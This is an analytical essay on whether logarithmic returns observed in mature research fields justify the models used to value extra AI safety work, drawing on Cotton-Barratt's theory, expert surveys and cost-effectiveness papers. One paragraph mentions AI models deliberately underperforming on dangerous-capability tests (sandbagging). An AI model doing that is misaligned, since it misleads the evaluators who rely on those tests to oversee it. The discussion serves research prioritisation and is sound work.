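# Do research returns in mature fields justify logarithmic models of AI safety work?

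## What logarithmic returns are, and the argument from other fields to AI safety

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. People who fund it or are considering working on it want to know how much an extra year of work lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and how that compares with an extra year spent on pandemics or malaria. The answer depends on how the risk falls as research effort grows. Nobody has measured that curve, because the catastrophe has not happened and we cannot observe what the risk would be with twice as many safety researchers. Anyone estimating the benefit of more research therefore has to assume a shape for the curve. The usual choice is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total effort produces the same benefit. Its supporters appeal partly to theory and partly to the record of older fields such as semiconductors,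 agriculture and medicine.

The worry behind AI safety research comes from how companies build AI. Developers adjust the trillions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs look right, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the network will do in a new situation. Alignment research looks for ways to give a system the goals its developers intended, and control research looks for ways to limit the damage if that fails. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of a career guide for people who want to do good, estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

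### The curve

Write E for the effort stock, meaning all the relevant research effort accumulated so far, in researcher-years or dollars, and B for the benefit it has produced. Returns are logarithmic when

B = a + b ln(E)

where ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the level and b the steepness. The marginal value, which is the benefit that one more unit of effort adds, is the slope of this curve, b/E. Doubling the stock adds b ln(2E) − b ln(E) = b ln 2, or about 0.69b, and E has dropped out. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years therefore buys exactly as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. But the small field pays 100 researcher-years for that gain and the large field pays 10,000, so on average a researcher-year in the large field buys a hundredth as much.

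Other curves give very different answers to the same comparison:

| Curve | Formula | Marginal value | Gain from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years, relative to the gain from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: every researcher-year adds the same | B = cE | c | 100 times as large |
| Square root: returns diminish, but slowly | B = c√E | c/(2√E) | 10 times as large |
| Logarithmic: every doubling adds the same | B = a + b ln(E) | b/E | equal |
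| Saturating exponential: every researcher-year closes the same share of the remaining gap | B = M(1 − e^(−E/k)) | (M/k)e^(−E/k) | about 1/1,900 as large, if k = 1,000 |

The choice of curve matters less for the next researcher than the table might suggest. Suppose someone believes that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The next researcher-year is then worth 0.0010 percentage points on a linear curve, 0.0012 on a square-root curve and 0.0014 on a logarithmic one. These differences are small given how rough the starting guess is, but they can become large when the same person applies the estimate to a field of another size. With a stock of 100,000 researcher-years, the linear figure is still 0.0010, while the square-root figure is 0.00012 and the logarithmic figure is 0.000014, so linear and logarithmic returns differ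 by a factor of about 70.

"The same benefit" per doubling also needs a unit. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and each doubling removes two percentage points, the chance falls to 18%, then 16%, and reaches zero after ten doublings. If each doubling instead removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the chance falls to 18%, then 16.2%, and is still about 7% after ten doublings. Only the percentage-point version is strictly logarithmic, though the two give nearly the same figures for the first two doublings.

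The logarithmic formula cannot be literally true for very small or very large values of E. As E approaches zero, ln(E) approaches minus infinity, and as E grows, the benefit grows without limit, even though a probability cannot fall below zero. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who made much of the case for the assumption in a series of essays, therefore states his "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many disparate problems and only "over a reasonable range". He warns that the approximation can break down towards the beginning or end of a field.

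Whether E should count recent effort or all past effort depends on how long the results last. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* contrasts malaria nets with a malaria vaccine. Nets last about two years, so the logarithmic relation holds for spending within a two-year period. A vaccine is a one-off solution, so the relation applies to everything ever spent on the question. Research that aims at lasting answers is like the vaccine, so E should be the total effort to date. This total can be much larger than a year's effort. By a formula that Cotton-Barratt gives for steadily growing fields, a field that has always grown by 25% a year has a total of five times its current annual effort, so a thousand people working this year would imply a total of 5,000 researcher-years.

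### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The logarithmic assumption usually enters a comparison of causes by way of a formula, and it is easy to miss. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created the framework behind it, which rates a problem by its importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt gave a precise version in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*. Let U be the total value achieved and S the share of the problem solved. Then

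dU/dE = (dU/dS) × (dS ÷ (dE/E)) × (1/E)

The first factor, importance, is the value of solving a little more of the problem. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort solves. The third, neglectedness, is one divided by the effort already there, since an extra researcher-year is a 1% increase on a stock of 100 and a 0.01% increase on a stock of 10,000. When the three are multiplied, the other terms cancel and leave the marginal value of extra effort. Cotton-Barratt calls this factoring mathematically trivial but defends it by arguing that the factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

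Because it is only a cancellation, the formula holds for any curve at all. Fin Moorhouse, posting as finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, calls this bare version "assumption-free" and points out that for the same reason it is uninformative by itself about the prospects for future work. The assumption comes in when people hold tractability fixed while the amount of effort changes. Call tractability T, so that T = E × dS/dE. If T is a constant, then dS/dE = T/E, and the only curve with that slope is

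S = constant + T ln(E)

which is logarithmic returns again. On any other curve T moves as the field grows. With square-root returns T rises in proportion to √E, which undoes part of the division by E. With linear returns it rises in proportion to E and undoes all of it, so that the neglectedness of a problem tells you nothing about the value of joining. On a saturating exponential T climbs for a while and then collapses.

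In practice, people rarely re-estimate tractability each time a field grows. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, so a problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness and one with 1,000 scores 6. It separately scores solvability, its term for tractability, by the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, from 0.01% to 100%. If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000 and the assessor leaves its solvability score unchanged, the estimated value of one more person falls tenfold because the assessor has assumed logarithmic returns.

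The shape of the returns curve can make a large difference. In the framework's example, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on trying to end factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000. With equal tractability, an extra dollar solves at least 3,000 times as large a share of the factory-farming problem as of the global health problem. If both problems instead followed the same square-root curve, the share would be about 55 times as large at a ratio of 3,000.

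The framework's wording is also less precise than its arithmetic. It describes solvability in one place as the fraction of "the problem" that a doubling would solve and in another as the fraction of "the remaining problem". The curve is logarithmic if each doubling solves a constant fraction of the whole problem, but proportional if it solves a constant fraction of what remains, because each doubling then solves slightly less than the one before.

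None of this requires a logarithm, so choosing one for AI safety takes an argument. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (ITN is the three-factor framework, and a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) treats neglectedness as a position along the horizontal axis of a diminishing-returns curve. The post models that curve as "log-like" but lets readers substitute whichever function suits the case.

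### The transfer argument

The most familiar version of the argument comes from the 80,000 Hours career guide. 80,000 Hours argues that people take the best opportunities first, so later effort achieves less. As evidence it cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper on research into crop yields, medicine and semiconductor chips. It then moves from diminishing returns in general to logarithmic returns in particular, and concludes that if one problem has ten times the resources of another of similar scale, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. In a note, 80,000 Hours says the exact shape of the returns is hard to know. It calls the logarithmic form "most plausible" and the most widely used, but allows that returns might diminish even faster or slightly slower, or might even increase while fewer than 100 people work on an issue.

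Cotton-Barratt's essays derive the logarithmic curve theoretically from a wide spread in how hard problems are, and a companion piece, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), gives examples. The guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, presents the law as a first approximation and says that having both the theory and the examples helps in judging when to generalise it to new contexts. Cotton-Barratt writes that the assumption is simple, requires no knowledge of how far along a field is, and is useful "when I want a fast answer".

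AI safety is one of the new contexts. Here the inference from logarithmic returns in mature fields to logarithmic returns in AI safety, the transfer argument, has six premises once someone writes it out in full:

1. Mature fields show logarithmic returns. In fields such as semiconductors, agriculture and medicine, each doubling of the effort stock has added about the same amount of progress.
2. AI safety resembles those fields in the ways that matter. Whatever produces the logarithmic curve in them is at work in AI safety too.
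3. Research progress converts into a lower chance of catastrophe. The output of the older fields is higher yields, denser chips or longer lives. In AI safety the benefit is a fall in a probability, so equal steps of research progress have to bring equal falls in percentage points.
4. It is possible to count the effort stock. Someone can say which work belongs in E and add it up.
5. Past effort keeps its value. A researcher-year from a decade ago counts as much towards E as one from last year, even if the AI systems it dealt with are no longer in use.
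6. The curve holds over the range of effort that people expect, from today's stock up to the largest the field will reach.

The conclusion is that each doubling of accumulated AI safety effort, E, lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same number of percentage points, so one more researcher-year lowers it by about b/E, where b is a constant.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if the stock is 5,000 researcher-years, as in the growth example, and doubling it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. With the same effect per doubling, the estimate changes with how much past work is counted. If four-fifths of the old work no longer applies to current systems, the stock is 1,000 and the chance rises to about 1 in 70,000. If work by mainstream machine-learning researchers belongs in the total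 and brings it to 50,000, the chance drops to about 1 in 3.5 million.

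## Why a field of research might have logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt gives two theoretical reasons to expect logarithmic returns, even without data from older fields. The first, from 2014, concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty. It implies logarithmic returns ex ante, meaning in the expectations of someone who does not yet know how hard the problem is. The second, which accompanies his 2015 post of empirical examples, concerns a field with many separate problems. It implies logarithmic returns ex post, meaning that someone looking back over the field's history would see roughly equal progress from each doubling of effort. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and AI safety could meet those of one without meeting those of the other.

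### One problem of unknown difficulty

The 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* begins with problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or writing down a concrete description of human values. We do not know how hard these are, even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but we could estimate the cost fairly well.

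In the model, each problem has a threshold, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending at least D solves the whole problem. If you knew D, the returns curve would be a single step. When you're uncertain about D, the chance of success after spending a given amount is the probability that D is at most that amount, so the shape of the expected returns curve depends only on your beliefs about D.

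Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test of whether you are uncertain enough to use the model, which is that you should assign no more than 30% probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. On a logarithmic scale, beliefs that vague will usually form one broad, smooth hump, which is nearly flat over any short stretch. He therefore approximates them with a log-uniform prior, which treats the difficulty as equally likely to fall in any doubling within some range. In his illustration, the approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

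Suppose a problem will take somewhere between 100 and 102,400 researcher-years to solve, a range of ten doublings. On a log-uniform prior, each doubling has a 10% chance of being the one that solves the problem, so expected returns are logarithmic. But the actual returns will not look logarithmic, because they will all come in a single doubling.

A follow-up essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), applied this to choosing between causes. It gives the marginal value of work as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution, z is the effort so far and k measures tractability. The upper limit on difficulty affects k only through a logarithm. If one person thinks the solution could take up to a thousand times the effort spent so far, and another thinks up to a million times, their values of k differ only by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt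 concludes that guesses about difficulty rarely change the estimate by more than about a factor of ten, provided that success is plausible at the current level of effort. Where it isn't, as with a perpetual motion machine or sending people to other stars, k can be close to zero.

Partial knowledge can also make the flat prior inappropriate. If part of the task is routine work that will certainly require 1,000 units, the total cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000, there is a substantial probability that the total is 100,000. In both cases, some doublings are worth much more than others.

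The threshold is a simplification too. When a reader of the essay asked whether all-or-nothing success was a realistic model of technical progress, Cotton-Barratt agreed that it isn't always. The model also assumes that every unit of effort moves towards the threshold. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) instead models someone who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. A failure may then mean that the problem is hard or only that the approach was bad. Effort spent on a bad approach brings the solution no closer, so a count of researcher-years can overstate how thoroughly people have tried.

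### A field of many problems

The second argument assumes that each problem in a field has its own difficulty and benefit. The field solves problems one after another, and its total benefit is the sum of the benefits from those it has solved. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. Cotton-Barratt also assumes that hard problems are, on average, as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery is much bigger than the next biggest.

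The result is easiest to see if researchers always take the easiest remaining problem, which Cotton-Barratt calls difficulty-based selection. Suppose a field has ten problems that take 100 researcher-years each, ten that take 200, ten that take 400, and so on. Solving the first ten takes 1,000 researcher-years in total, the first twenty 3,000, the first thirty 7,000 and the first forty 15,000. After the first few groups, the field has to roughly double its total effort to solve each new group of ten. Since the groups are equally valuable on average, each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit.

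This result depends on all three assumptions. If benefit rises with the square root of difficulty, a problem a hundred times as hard is worth ten times as much. Each doubling of effort then adds about 41% more than the one before, and the field follows a square-root curve. If harder problems are worth less than easy ones, each doubling adds less than the one before. A field where all problems are equally difficult has linear returns until it runs out of problems. A single enormous discovery makes the curve jump when researchers reach it.

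Cotton-Barratt tests the argument on a field of 100 equally valuable problems. The first has difficulty 1 and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before it, so the hardest has difficulty 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, which is the sum for the first 99 problems; all 100 come to 2,610. Under difficulty-based selection, solving the first n problems costs

R = 20(1.05ⁿ − 1)

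and rearranging gives the number solved after spending R:

n = ln(1 + R/20) / ln(1.05)

Once R is much larger than 20, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, and each doubling of R adds about 14 problems (ln(2)/ln(1.05)).

Real researchers do not work strictly from the easiest problem to the hardest, so Cotton-Barratt considers two other rules. One is optimal selection, in which researchers know every problem's benefit and difficulty and start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If difficulties vary much more than benefits do, this order is close to the order of difficulty, and returns are again roughly logarithmic over a central range, though the range may be different. In the 100-problem field, all the benefits are equal, so the two orders are identical.

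Under naive selection, researchers know nothing about the problems and divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They still solve the easiest first, but their effort also accumulates on the harder ones. As they solve problems, they divide the same effort among fewer, so they solve the rest faster. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each doubling of effort solves.

| Total effort | Problems solved by the doubling, difficulty-based or optimal selection | Problems solved by the doubling, naive selection |
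|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 13 | 15 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 14 | 20 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 14 | 23 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 19 |

Cotton-Barratt measures the departure from logarithmic returns by the marginal rate of return, the number of problems that one more unit of effort solves. Between 200 and 1,000 units, this rate would fall by a factor of 5 if returns were logarithmic, and it falls by a factor of about 4 under naive selection. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it would fall by a factor of 2 if returns were logarithmic, but it falls by a factor of only 1.4 under naive selection. With 200 problems instead of 100, spread over more orders of magnitude, that 1.4 becomes 1.9.

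He doubts that the distortion matters much in practice. It arises because the list of unsolved problems shrinks, whereas in most real fields more work leads to more questions. The classification of finite simple groups, a huge mathematical project with a definite end, may be an exception. He also conjectures that researchers who know the benefits of each problem but not the difficulties do best by working on every problem at once, with effort in proportion to benefit.

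The first and last rows of the table show why Cotton-Barratt warns against relying on the approximation near the beginning or end of a field. At the beginning, the easiest problems are about equally hard, so returns under difficulty-based selection are nearly linear, and doubling the effort nearly doubles the number solved. At the end, few problems are left. Under difficulty-based selection, only six remain at 2,000 units of effort, and effort beyond 2,610 units achieves nothing. Applying the logarithmic rule to AI safety therefore assumes that the field is past its beginning and well short of its end.

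### The assumptions in AI safety

The many-problem argument requires a list of problems. For AI safety, the nearest thing to one is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part. They rated each area's importance by how strongly they agreed that resolving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances.

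These areas are much less clearly defined than the problems in Cotton-Barratt's model. "Interpretability foundations" and "multi-agent security", for example, have no clear point at which they are solved. The list also dated quickly. The survey closed in March 2025, and by the time the results came out in May, O'Brien and colleagues were reporting new challenges from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If new problems keep arriving and some of them are easy, researchers use up the easy problems less quickly, and returns diminish more slowly than the model predicts. But if new problems arrive because AI systems have become more dangerous, researchers may solve more problems without the total risk falling.

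The survey suggests that some areas are much harder than others. Average tractability scores range from 2.33 to 4.33 on a five-point scale, and O'Brien and colleagues identify eight important areas, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that probably need larger, multi-year programmes. But a respondent who disagrees that $10 million would make much difference could be thinking of a $50 million problem or a $50 billion one. We cannot tell from these answers whether difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude or bunched together.

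The survey is more informative about whether benefit and difficulty are independent. Across the 76 areas with enough ratings, the correlation between average importance and average tractability is about 0.5. Experts tended to rate the more important areas as easier to advance, which would make returns diminish faster than logarithmically. I would not put much weight on this figure, since many of the averages come from three or four people, and someone enthusiastic about an area may rate it highly on both questions. Much of the correlation also comes from a group of theoretical topics that scored low on both. Among the 40 areas that scored at least 4 for importance, the correlation is only about 0.2.

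A more recent source, Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), suggests the opposite. It summarises an agenda that the security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, informed by more than 20 experts. According to the summary, many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, because they need deep technical research or action by governments and large institutions. If AI safety as a whole is like that, returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. But the agenda covers only security, and the survey also found its largest gaps between importance and tractability mostly in security. The sign of the correlation may therefore depend on the part of the field, and neither source gives a good reason to assume the correlation is zero.

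The assumption that no discovery is worth far more than the others looks the most doubtful to me. Suppose the 90th problem in the 100-problem field is worth as much as the other 99 combined. Under difficulty-based selection, going from 400 to 800 units of effort adds 14 units of benefit, and going from 800 to 1,600 adds 112. A reliable alignment method for very capable AI systems could be such a discovery, since it might make much of the work on control unnecessary. finm notes that alignment could be anywhere from very easy to extraordinarily difficult, which describes one problem of unknown difficulty better than a field of many. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 list of single problems includes describing human values, and he warns that nearly all the difficulty of such a problem may lie in one sub-question.

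However, much current work does not depend on one breakthrough. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, monitoring AI agents and protecting model weights from theft could each reduce risk even if alignment remains unsolved. O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated several such areas highly. But their scale doesn't show how much risk each area would remove, because an area that would remove 2% of the risk and one that would remove 60% could both earn "strongly agree".

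If one discovery does dominate, Cotton-Barratt advises using the single-problem model instead, or perhaps a hybrid of the two. Returns would then be logarithmic only in expectation, given our ignorance of how much work the problem requires. This would weaken the transfer argument, because progress in semiconductors and agriculture came from many improvements adding up over decades. The histories of those fields can support a claim about returns ex post in similar fields, but they are very little evidence of how much work one unsolved problem will take.

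Adding up the benefits of solving separate problems also assumes that solving one does not change the difficulty or value of the others. Mathematics, where people can at least write down their problems, provides a recent counterexample. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that one influential result was followed within days by solutions to other important problems using related techniques. When solving one problem makes others easier, returns diminish more slowly than the model predicts and may even increase for a while.

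In AI safety, the value of one solution can also depend on others. Some models may deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. As long as nobody can detect this reliably, a good result on any such test is less reassuring, so progress on detection would raise the value of work on all the tests. In the extreme case, safety might require solving every problem on the list. The 100-problem field would then deliver no benefit until the last problem was solved, at 2,610 units of effort, so it would behave like a single problem with a threshold.

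### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

*Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post about whether thinking for longer has logarithmic returns, raises a more basic objection. In one of its models, someone chooses between lines of inquiry whose promise ranges over many orders of magnitude, and starts with the most promising. The post questions why promise should be spread so widely, and concedes that to a large extent "this model assumes the conclusion".

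The post's model spreads out the promise of lines of inquiry, whereas Cotton-Barratt's spreads out the difficulty of problems, but the objection applies to his as well. With equal benefits and difficulty-based selection, the distribution of difficulties fixes the shape of the returns curve. By choosing the distribution, you can produce any of the four curves from the comparison of linear, square-root, logarithmic and saturating returns:

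| Distribution of difficulties | Returns curve |
|---|---|
| All problems are equally hard | Linear |
| Each doubling of difficulty contains twice as many problems as the one before | Square root, once past the easiest problems |
| Each doubling contains the same number | Logarithmic, once past the easiest problems |
| Each doubling contains half as many | Saturating exponential |

So saying that each doubling of difficulty contains the same number of problems is almost the same as saying that returns are logarithmic. A wide spread alone doesn't guarantee logarithmic returns either. In the post's model, if every line of inquiry takes the same time and each is a tenth as promising as the one before, all the later ones together add only 11% to the first. Progress then approaches a ceiling, although the post notes that it can look much like a logarithm over a substantial range.

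I think the best reply is that the argument requires a weaker assumption than an exactly even spread. If difficulties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of problems within a factor of 100 of the middle in either direction, then at the upper edge of that range each doubling of difficulty contains only about 14% fewer problems than the doubling before. Someone who knew only that the spread was wide and smooth could therefore expect something close to logarithmic returns over several doublings, without having chosen the distribution to get that answer. Different selection rules also give similar results, so the conclusion does not depend on researchers being especially well informed.

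This reply relies on problems varying widely in difficulty. If two-thirds of problems lie within a factor of about 3 of the middle difficulty, each doubling of difficulty at the upper edge of that range contains about 45% fewer problems than the one before. That is close to the last row of the table, where returns saturate. The reply therefore needs evidence of how widely difficulties vary that doesn't come from the returns curve itself.

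A reader of Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had followed a Pareto distribution, which is related to the log-uniform prior that the essay also discusses. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had not really been defending that distribution, and pointed to other people's arguments for it. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by the research group AI Impacts, comes closer to answering the question. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and estimated how long they had stayed open. The times to proof fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so mathematicians settle about 0.7% of the remaining conjectures each year.

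Converting years to effort requires the further assumption that mathematical effort has grown by a steady percentage each year. If it has, equal periods of time contain equal numbers of doublings of effort, and each doubling settles the same share of the conjectures still open. This is the proportional version of logarithmic returns, and it suggests that these conjectures vary widely in difficulty. However, AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data. Conjectures proved within a month rarely become famous, so the data omit most of the easy ones. The data also record how long each conjecture stayed open rather than how much work went into it, and a conjecture can stay open for decades because hardly anyone is trying to prove it.

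## How the value of one more AI safety researcher has been calculated

People who estimate the value of one more AI safety researcher usually start with a larger change that is easier to imagine. Daniel Dewey and Cotton-Barratt, when both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an online tool that starts with a doubling of the whole field. The user enters three estimates:

- R, the chance that highly capable AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent), allowing for all the safety work that people will do
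- N, the number of safety researchers by the time developers build such systems
- f, the share of the bad scenarios that doubling the safety work would avert

The chance that one more researcher averts the catastrophe is then Rf/N. Someone who enters 10%, 1,000 and 5% gets 1 in 200,000.

Dividing by N gives each of the extra researchers an equal share of the credit, which treats returns as linear between N and 2N. The logarithmic assumption enters when you change N. If you expect the field to reach 10,000 people rather than 1,000 and leave f at 5%, the answer falls to 1 in 2 million, and you have assumed that a doubling achieves as much in a large field as in a small one. This is the proportional version of logarithmic returns, because f is a share of the remaining risk.

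Dewey and Cotton-Barratt called the method crude and expected its answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. One reader complained that it replaced one confusing quantity with two others. Dewey agreed that the new quantities were hard to estimate, but found them much easier to have direct intuitions about than the original question.

The method goes back to Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), which argues that early work is worth more than late work, other things being equal, because we don't know when a risk will arrive and more people will probably be working on it later. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive after a total of 5,000 researcher-years of work or after 50,000. On a logarithmic curve, a year of work done now is worth b/5,000 in the first case and b/50,000 in the second, or 0.00011b on average. A year of work done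 between the two dates helps only in the second case, so it is worth 0.00001b on average, an eleventh as much. The tool uses a single N, so it doesn't account for this difference between early and late work.

It also misses other reasons why timing matters. Dewey conceded that it leaves out early research that sets a field's direction or defines its paradigm. It also leaves out work that people must do in sequence, where hiring ten times as many researchers doesn't produce the answer ten times sooner. A logarithmic curve treats all researcher-years as interchangeable. One of the tool's two authors guessed that the omissions change the answer by less than a factor of ten, partly because anything that makes the field larger at the end probably makes it larger along the way too. A later calculator, *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, treats progress in AI and AI safety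 as independent, although advanced AI could speed up safety research.

### 500 researchers and a 3% guess

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed published use of the method in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, which could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Most of them are associated with ALLFED, an organisation that works on such foods and could gain from a favourable result.

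For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the field will eventually have 500 researchers and that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad scenarios. Both numbers are the means of wide distributions. Dividing the 3% equally among 500 extra researchers gives 0.006% each. But if returns diminish, the first extra researcher achieves more than the last, and Denkenberger and colleagues put the first one's contribution at about 1.4 times the average.

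That factor follows from the logarithmic curve, B = a + b ln(E). Going from N researchers to 2N adds b ln 2, so

average value of the N extra researchers = b ln(2)/N

value of the first extra researcher = b/N

and the ratio is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. By the end of the doubling, the marginal value has halved, to 0.72 times the average. On a straight line, every extra researcher is worth the average, so choosing a logarithm instead raises the value of the next one by only 44%. The estimate of the doubling itself is far less certain. Denkenberger and colleagues give it a 90% range from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of 100.

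The rest of the calculation is multiplication. They estimate that adding one researcher now eventually brings the total number added to 2.3, because newcomers attract others, and that a career costs $6 million. They get the chance of an AI catastrophe by averaging two methods, and the means they report work out at about 5.4%. With every input at its mean, one more career lowers that chance by

5.4% × (3%/500) × 1.44 × 2.3 ≈ 0.0011 percentage points

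or about 1 in 93,000. This is a rough guide to what the model implies, since Denkenberger and colleagues ran it with thousands of random draws from the distributions.

At $6 million per career, the same inputs imply that $1 billion lowers existential risk by about 0.18 percentage points. In a later reply to a reviewer, Denkenberger and colleagues quoted an estimate for the last dollar spent by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That estimate implies a reduction of 0.0005 percentage points per $1 billion, about 360 times less. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second covers existential risk in general and the grantmaker's last dollar comes after a lot of other spending. On a logarithmic curve, though, ten times as much prior spending would explain only a tenfold difference.

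### The comparison with resilient foods

The logarithm matters much more when Denkenberger and colleagues compare the two causes. They value AI safety "at the $3 billion margin", which is the cost of the 500 expected researchers at $6 million each. An extra dollar adds to what others will spend anyway, and donors had already pledged over $1 billion. For resilient foods, on which people had so far spent less than $1 million, they estimate the benefit of spending about $100 million in total, partly from a survey that eight researchers answered.

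To get the value of a single dollar from an estimate for the whole $100 million, they assume that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the money already spent. A dollar spent after the first million is then worth 100 times as much as the 100-millionth. In the survey-based model, the next dollar for resilient foods is on average 400 times as cost-effective as a dollar for AI safety, and the 100-millionth dollar is 6 times as cost-effective. In the same model, the probability that a dollar for resilient foods is more cost-effective than one for AI safety is about 98% for the next dollar and about 84% for the 100-millionth. In a second model, with inputs chosen by Sandberg, these probabilities are about 99% and 93%.

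They did not try other curves, but the effect is easy to estimate. The table uses their estimates for the first $100 million of food research and for doubling AI safety work, and changes only the curve that both causes follow. Each figure is the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods divided by that of AI safety at the $3 billion margin.

| Curve | Next dollar for resilient foods | Average over $100 million | 100-millionth dollar |
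|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (as published) | 400 | 20 | 6 |
| Square root | about 130 | about 24 | about 13 |
| Linear | about 29 | about 29 | about 29 |

Resilient foods do better in every row because the estimate for the whole $100 million already favours them strongly. But the 400-fold advantage of the next dollar comes mostly from the curve.

An earlier paper with the same AI model, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), depends even more on the curve. It compares AI safety work with preparations for a catastrophe that disables electricity, such as an extreme solar storm. People had spent less than $100,000 on these preparations, so on a logarithmic curve the next dollar is worth at least 300 times as much as the 30-millionth. In one of the paper's two models, the probability that the preparations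 are more cost-effective than AI safety work is about 99% for the next dollar and about 50% for the 30-millionth. The two estimates differ only in the position on the curve.

Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, raised the problem in an evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for *The Unjournal*, which publishes experts' assessments of research. Bates thought the paper's whole premise depended on the logarithmic assumption and was surprised that its authors had tested no other relationship between funding and value. He also doubted that returns on resilient foods follow a smooth curve. On his reading, inventing a food costs about $86 million and spending less than that produces no value by itself, as in the single-problem model with a known threshold.

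Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the money would pay for separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, and that some of the early research is cheap and raises the chance of success. This fairly answers the threshold objection and gives a reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that the first dollars are worth 100 times as much as the last. A second evaluator, the risk analyst Anca Hanea, also noted that Denkenberger's team had not tested the structure of its models.

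They base their claim that the result is robust on a different test. They moved the inputs for resilient foods to the pessimistic ends of their ranges and found that reversing the conclusion about the next dollar took three to five such changes. They did not vary the AI inputs, on the grounds that an earlier project had already examined the uncertainties in that part of the model.

The value of each dollar spent on AI safety also depends on the field's total funding. If that total were $300 million instead of $3 billion, and doubling it still averted 3% of the bad scenarios, each dollar would be worth ten times as much. The 100-millionth dollar for resilient foods would then do worse than AI safety on average.

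### From a forum comment to a career calculator

Another figure, 5–10% per doubling, comes from a reply to an estimate posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. The estimate was the chance that the whole alignment community would avert a disaster (10% in one scenario), divided by the expected number of people in the community. A commenter objected that this gives the average value of a researcher, whereas someone choosing a career needs the marginal value, which should be lower.

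This is consistent with the factor of 1.44, because the two averages cover different people. Denkenberger and colleagues average over the next 500 researchers, the first of whom achieves more than the average. The forum estimate averages over everyone since the field began, including the early researchers who had the best opportunities. If returns were logarithmic from the first researcher to the thousandth, the next researcher would be worth about a seventh of that average.

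The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort. The results would be similar to the original but a bit smaller, the commenter wrote, "if we thought" that the next doubling was worth a 5–10% relative reduction in risk. That figure was an illustration, offered without evidence. The estimate's author accepted the objection but corrected the spreadsheet with a different curve, an exponential decay whose rate depends on the user's guess about the effect of halving the community.

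Another reader doubted that anyone could specify the right curve. A leading researcher might have almost no chance of solving the problem alone, while a large organisation built around them might have a good chance. If each doubling of effort removes 5% of the remaining risk, a hundredfold increase removes only about 29% of the original risk, however well the new people work together.

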